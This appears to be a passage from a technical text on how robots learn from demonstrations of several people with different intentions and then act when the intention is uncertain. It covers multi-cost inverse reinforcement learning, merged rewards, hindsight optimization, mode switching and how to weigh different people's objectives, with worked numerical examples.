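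Most tests of models with several cost functions use scripted or computer-trained experts, whose intentions the experimenters chose. Driving data provide a harder test because nobody assigned the drivers their preferences. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares one cost function with several in continuous control, using unlabelled demonstrations.

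Their method groups demonstrations with similar features, such as speed and acceleration, and fits one cost function to each group with Levine and Koltun's local method. To predict a driver's next movements, it finds the group that best matches the driver's last few moments and plans a path with that group's cost function. A second version fits a cost function to each demonstration instead of each group, and uses the nearest demonstration's cost function.

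They first tested both versions on simulated trajectories of a point that had to reach a target state. Each trajectory minimised

Σ (q‖x‖² + r u²),

where x is the distance from the target in position and speed, and u is the control input. Only the ratio q/r affects the best path.

The ratios came from two groups, one averaging 4 and the other 0.4. A point from the first group responds about three times as strongly to a position error, because over a long horizon the best response grows with the square root of q/r. On 200 new trajectories, the average prediction error was 5.6 centimetres with one cost, 1.0 with two groups and 0.3 with the nearest demonstration's cost. When Sun and colleagues averaged the costs of more neighbours, a small-scale form of pooling, the error rose again.

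They then used 270 recordings of people driving through two roundabouts, one in Germany and one in the United States, with 210 for learning and 60 for testing. They selected drivers who had little interaction with other vehicles, so traffic is less likely to explain the differences between them. Models with several cost functions captured the drivers' behaviour better than a model with one, and the learned driving styles matched those that participants in a user study perceived. The shapes of the two roundabouts may account for some of the grouping. The models with several cost functions also use the driver's recent movements to choose between them, whereas a single fixed cost function cannot adapt to the driver.

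The highway study by Huang and colleagues also found an advantage for personal rewards, though overlap between its training and test segments probably exaggerates it. The study's score counts only the closest of three predictions, so a model isn't penalized for including two routes that the driver would never take. Outside driving, Islam's group-specific policies predicted the choices of a later class of students better than a single policy did, and models with two or three intentions described the movements of mice better than models with one.

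In these driving studies, using a single cost function made predictions less accurate but still useful, whereas the regression policy in the tissue task was useless. One likely reason is that drivers on the same road mostly differ in how much they value speed or comfort, so a compromise between their cost functions still describes a plausible driver. Prediction error does not measure how passengers would feel about a car that drove this way.

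## Choosing an action when the intention is unknown

A robot that has learned a separate cost function for each intention still has to identify which one applies to the person it is serving. If it can't do so before it has to act, it must choose one action under several possible cost functions, and the standard way of choosing can reintroduce the averaging.

### The merged reward

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues derive the standard rule. Let bₖ be the probability that the current person has intention k, with reward rₖ, and let f(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The policy's expected reward is

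Σₖ bₖ Σ f(s, a) rₖ(s, a) = Σ f(s, a) [Σₖ bₖ rₖ(s, a)],

where the sums without a subscript run over all states and actions. The sums can change places because f does not depend on which intention is the right one. The bracket on the right is a single reward, the probability-weighted average of the rewards. The robot therefore maximises its expected reward by planning with this merged reward as if it were the only one. The same holds for minimising a merged cost.

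Unlike a pooled fit, merging averages the costs themselves instead of people's behaviour, and the probabilities can change from one person to the next.

The derivation assumes that the rewards share a common scale. Multiplying one person's reward by ten would not change their best behaviour, but it would give them ten times as much influence on the merged reward. The maximum entropy model sets the scale by how consistently people act, so someone who is worse at steering has less influence, even if they care just as much about the target. If the person aiming for +1 in the obstacle example steered with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, their fitted cost would be 12.5(y − 1)², a quarter as steep as the other person's. With equal probabilities, the merged cost would then be lowest at −0.6 instead of 0.

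The derivation also assumes that the robot learns nothing more about the person before it finishes acting. Otherwise a policy could behave differently for different people, and f would depend on the intention.

### How averaging returns

Suppose the robot knows the two costs exactly, 50(y + 1)² and 50(y − 1)², and gives probability p to the person wanting +1. The expected cost of passing at y is

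50(1 − p)(y + 1)² + 50p(y − 1)² = 50[y − (2p − 1)]² + 200p(1 − p).

The best position is 2p − 1, the average of the two targets weighted by their probabilities. When p is between 0.25 and 0.75, this position lies inside the obstacle, so the robot drives into the obstacle even if EM has separated the two intentions perfectly.

The learned costs include no collision penalty. Adding a shared penalty of more than 12.5 keeps the robot out of the obstacle for every value of p. But in cases where it would have collided, the robot now passes at 0.5 or −0.5, scraping the edge of the obstacle, where almost no demonstrator went.

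The result is very different if each person has a bounded cost,

c(y) = 1 − exp(−(y − g)² / (2s²)),

where g is the target and s = 0.3. This cost is close to 1 everywhere except near the target, so someone who wants +1 considers 0 nearly as bad as −1. The table gives the expected costs when p is 0.6, without a collision penalty.

| Robot passes at | Expected quadratic cost | Expected bounded cost |
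|---|---|---|
| 0.2, the weighted average | 48 | 0.98 |
| 0.5, the edge of the obstacle | 52.5 | 0.85 |
| 1, the likelier target | 80 | 0.40 |

The difference comes from how strongly a distant target pulls on the robot. A quadratic cost gets steeper with distance, so when the robot is at +1, the target at −1 pulls hard and the target at +1 does not pull at all. Moving towards the middle therefore always lowers the expected cost. A bounded cost flattens out with distance, so when the robot is at +1, the target at −1 exerts almost no pull.

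The bounded cost curves upwards only within 0.3 of its target. Between −0.7 and 0.7 both people's costs curve downwards, so any weighted average of them does too, and no position there can minimise it. But if s is 1 or more and the targets are equally likely, the best position is the middle again.

Demonstrations may not be enough to tell which cost function has the right shape. Multiplying the bounded cost by 9 gives it the same curvature at the target as 50(y − 1)², so the two predict nearly the same positions for that person. They differ mainly far from the target, where there are no recordings. The engineer's choice of function can therefore determine whether the robot compromises.

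If the two gaps are only strategies for reaching the same goal, averaging is the wrong rule, as it was for the two elbow postures. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) describe a robot arm that helps a person steer it with a joystick. When there are several ways to grasp the same object, the robot uses the lowest of their costs. When the person might want any of several objects, it averages the costs for those objects, weighting each by the probability that the person wants that object.

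### Updating, asking and waiting

The robot can update the probability of each intention while the person acts by applying Bayes' rule to the actions so far, as the E-step of EM does to whole demonstrations. Javdani and colleagues estimate the probability of a joystick input, given an intention, as exp(−w), where w is the extra cost of that input compared with the best one, assuming the person continues optimally after either. Suppose the two gaps are equally likely at first, and the person's first input has no extra cost if they want the right gap but an extra cost of 1 if they want the left. The odds of the right gap then rise from 1 to e, or about 2.7, and its probability rises from 50% to 73%.

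With quadratic costs, the best position after this update is 0.46, which is still inside the obstacle. A second input like the first raises the probability to 88% and moves the best position to 0.76, which is outside the obstacle. Updating prevents the collision only if the evidence arrives early enough.

The robot must infer the person's goal only from the person's inputs. If it also counted the movements it had caused itself, helping towards a goal would make that goal look more likely, and the robot would reinforce its first guess.

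Bayes' rule also divides all the probability among the listed intentions, even if the person wants something that isn't on the list. Ewerton and colleagues therefore include a "freelance" plan with a very large variance, which hardly pushes on the person's hand. If the freelance plan's probability passes one half, the robot plans a new route from the current position. Their filter also allows a tiny chance that the person switches plans, so no plan's probability reaches zero. When ten people steered a virtual pole through openings in a wall, the guidance reduced collisions without significantly changing how much in control they felt.

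Merging assumes that the robot will learn nothing more about the person's goal, whereas Javdani and colleagues assume that it will learn the goal at the next step. In their method, hindsight optimization, the robot calculates the cost of finishing the task under each known goal for each possible action, then averages these costs. For the two quadratic costs with equal probabilities, the expected cost is 50 under merging and 0 under hindsight optimization. The true value lies between these, depending on what the person reveals in time.

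A robot that expects to learn the person's intention without asking has no reason to ask. Javdani and colleagues accept this because the person steers continuously and so keeps providing information. They also cite research in which people found it frustrating to be treated as a source of answers. A passenger who is not steering provides no such information, so asking makes more sense. With quadratic costs, a reliable answer reduces the expected cost by 200p(1 − p), which is 50 when p is 0.5, 18 when it is 0.9 and about 2 when it is 0.99. The robot should ask if this reduction is larger than the penalty for interrupting the passenger.

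A robot loses little by waiting for better evidence of a person's intention if the first part of the movement suits every intention. In one of Javdani and colleagues' experiments, people steered a robot arm to pick up a bite of food from a plate. A conventional system, which helped only when its confidence in one goal was high enough, took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that level and helped for only 31% of the time. Hindsight optimization turned the fork the right way and moved it towards all the bites from the start. People finished faster and with less joystick input when using hindsight optimization, and they preferred it to the conventional system.

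Users did not prefer the method in a simpler grasping task. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) had already reported mixed ratings for an earlier version, and users described a trade-off between speed and control.

Sometimes no movement helps with every goal. If the robot's hand is directly between two objects, moving towards one means moving away from the other. In the obstacle example, driving straight ahead keeps both gaps available, but only for a while. At a constant speed, halving the remaining distance to the obstacle quadruples the sideways acceleration needed to reach a gap.

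If the robot has to act without learning more, and a compromise is useless, it should choose the most likely intention instead of drawing one at random. When two intentions have probabilities of 80% and 20%, always choosing the more likely one is wrong 20% of the time, while drawing one in proportion to the probabilities is wrong 32% of the time.

### Keeping to one route

Even when either route is acceptable, a robot can fail if it repeatedly chooses between them. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) points out that if a policy samples each action independently, consecutive actions can come from different modes and make the robot jitter between two valid paths. *SEAM* (2026) notes that sampling whole chunks of actions only moves the problem to the boundaries between chunks.

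Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLA*, calculate how often this happens. If p(z) and p′(z) are the probabilities of mode z at two consecutive decisions, then

P(switch) = 1 − Σ p(z) p′(z).

If a robot chooses independently among M equally likely modes at each of two decisions, it switches modes with probability 1 − 1/M, which is 50% for two modes and 75% for four.

Frequent switching produces an average again. Suppose the robot takes 25 steps to reach the obstacle, and each step moves it 0.04 to the left or right, so that 25 steps in the same direction take it to −1 or +1. If it tosses a fair coin to decide the direction, the chance that it ends up inside the obstacle depends on how often it tosses:

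| The robot chooses a direction | Chance of hitting the obstacle |
|---|---|
| At every step | 98.5% |
| Every five steps | 62.5% |
| Once | 0% |

Five-step chunks reduce wavering between routes, but a code that stays fixed for the whole run, as in InfoGAIL, prevents it. The example assumes that both routes remain equally likely wherever the robot is. In practice, drifting to one side can settle the choice, as it can for a regression policy that replans often, so wavering is a risk mainly when the robot can't tell from its observation which route it has already chosen.

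People avoid wavering because they remember their choice. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) note in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* that demonstrators tie their current actions to past ones to commit to going left or right. A policy that sees only the latest camera image lacks this memory.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the main reason robots benefit from carrying out long chunks of actions without replanning. When they trained policies on simulated experts whose actions depended only on the current state, replanning at every step generally worked best. The same was true when the experts' actions depended on the past, provided the policy could see enough of that past. Long chunks partly make up for a policy's short memory, but they make the robot slower to correct mistakes.

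Lian and colleagues tested memory on 12 simulated tasks in which the current image is ambiguous, such as whether a piece of bread is on its way to the pan or back to the plate. A policy given only the current image succeeded 9.0% of the time. Adding a summary of roughly the last half second raised this to 45.8%. Only one continuation is correct in these tasks, so the history helped the robot identify the intended action as well as act consistently.

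*ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) better isolates the effect of consistency. Its policy learns where demonstrations branch, chooses a mode there and keeps it until the end. On the simulated Kitchen benchmark, it completed all four subtasks in 45.2% of runs, compared with 29.3% for a policy that chose again at every prediction. An earlier version with the same trained networks picked a new mode whenever the arm seemed to have stalled, about four times per run, and completed all four in only 23.0% of runs. Choosing again after each completed subtask gave 42.7%, so changing modes at a natural break did much less harm than changing in the middle of a movement.

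These figures compare policies trained in the same way and do not show that commitment is necessary for good results. Yang's own diffusion policy never completed all four subtasks, but a published diffusion model with different training and control settings completed all four in every test run.

Commitment can also keep a robot on a route that no longer works. When Yang blocked the chosen route with a wall that the policies had never seen, ElevateHead and the other policies that sample a route succeeded in only 33% to 48% of runs. Several methods therefore favour the old plan without making it permanent:

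- *IMLE Policy* (2025) draws several candidate paths and takes the one closest to the rest of the previous plan, but drops this requirement periodically.
- *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) fixes the actions that the robot is about to carry out anyway and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them.
- *SegDiff* (2026) keeps to the old plan if a new prediction belongs to a different mode, as long as the old plan still fits the latest observation.
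- *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) compares the predicted consequences of several candidate chunks and replans sooner if they disagree.

How readily a robot should switch modes depends on what the modes represent. If they are strategies, the robot has little reason to switch unless its route is blocked. If they are intentions, sticking with a random choice gives half the people the wrong result in the 50/50 case, so new evidence about what the person wants is a good reason to switch if there is still time.

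### Whose objective to serve

The robot needs starting probabilities before it has observed the person. These can come from the proportions in the fitted mixture, which measure how often each intention appears in the recordings. If one volunteer supplied 80 of 100 demonstrations and another supplied 20, the mixture gives the first volunteer's intention a probability of 80%, even if both people will use the robot equally often. With quadratic costs, the robot would then pass 0.4 from the first volunteer's target and 1.6 from the second's. The engineer can correct the probabilities by finding out who will use the robot.

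Better sampling does not help if the robot has to serve both people at once, for example as passengers in the same car. Both intentions are then present, so there are no probabilities to assign. The merged cost has the same form as before, but its weights now express how much each person's wishes should count. Neither how often a person appears in the data nor how steadily they steer is a reason to give their wishes more weight, but both affect the result if the engineer uses the fitted proportions and costs unchanged.

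A similar problem arises when people compare options instead of demonstrating a task. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when a standard model learns one score per option from many people's comparisons, without knowing who made them, it ranks the options by Borda count and not by average benefit. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average benefit is 1.2, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. No method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because they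 do not record how much each person cares. They also warn that people can gain by misreporting their preferences, and that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

For two passengers with targets of −1 and +1 and no obstacle in the way, several rules are defensible. Weighting their quadratic costs 80/20 in favour of the passenger at +1 puts the car at 0.6, where that passenger's cost is 8 and the other's is 128. Equal weights put the car at 0, where each has a cost of 50, and this also minimizes the higher of the two costs. Taking turns between the targets gives each passenger an average cost of 100, so with quadratic costs both would prefer the middle. With the bounded costs, both would prefer taking turns, because each passenger's cost is 0.996 in the middle but averages 0.5 when they alternate.
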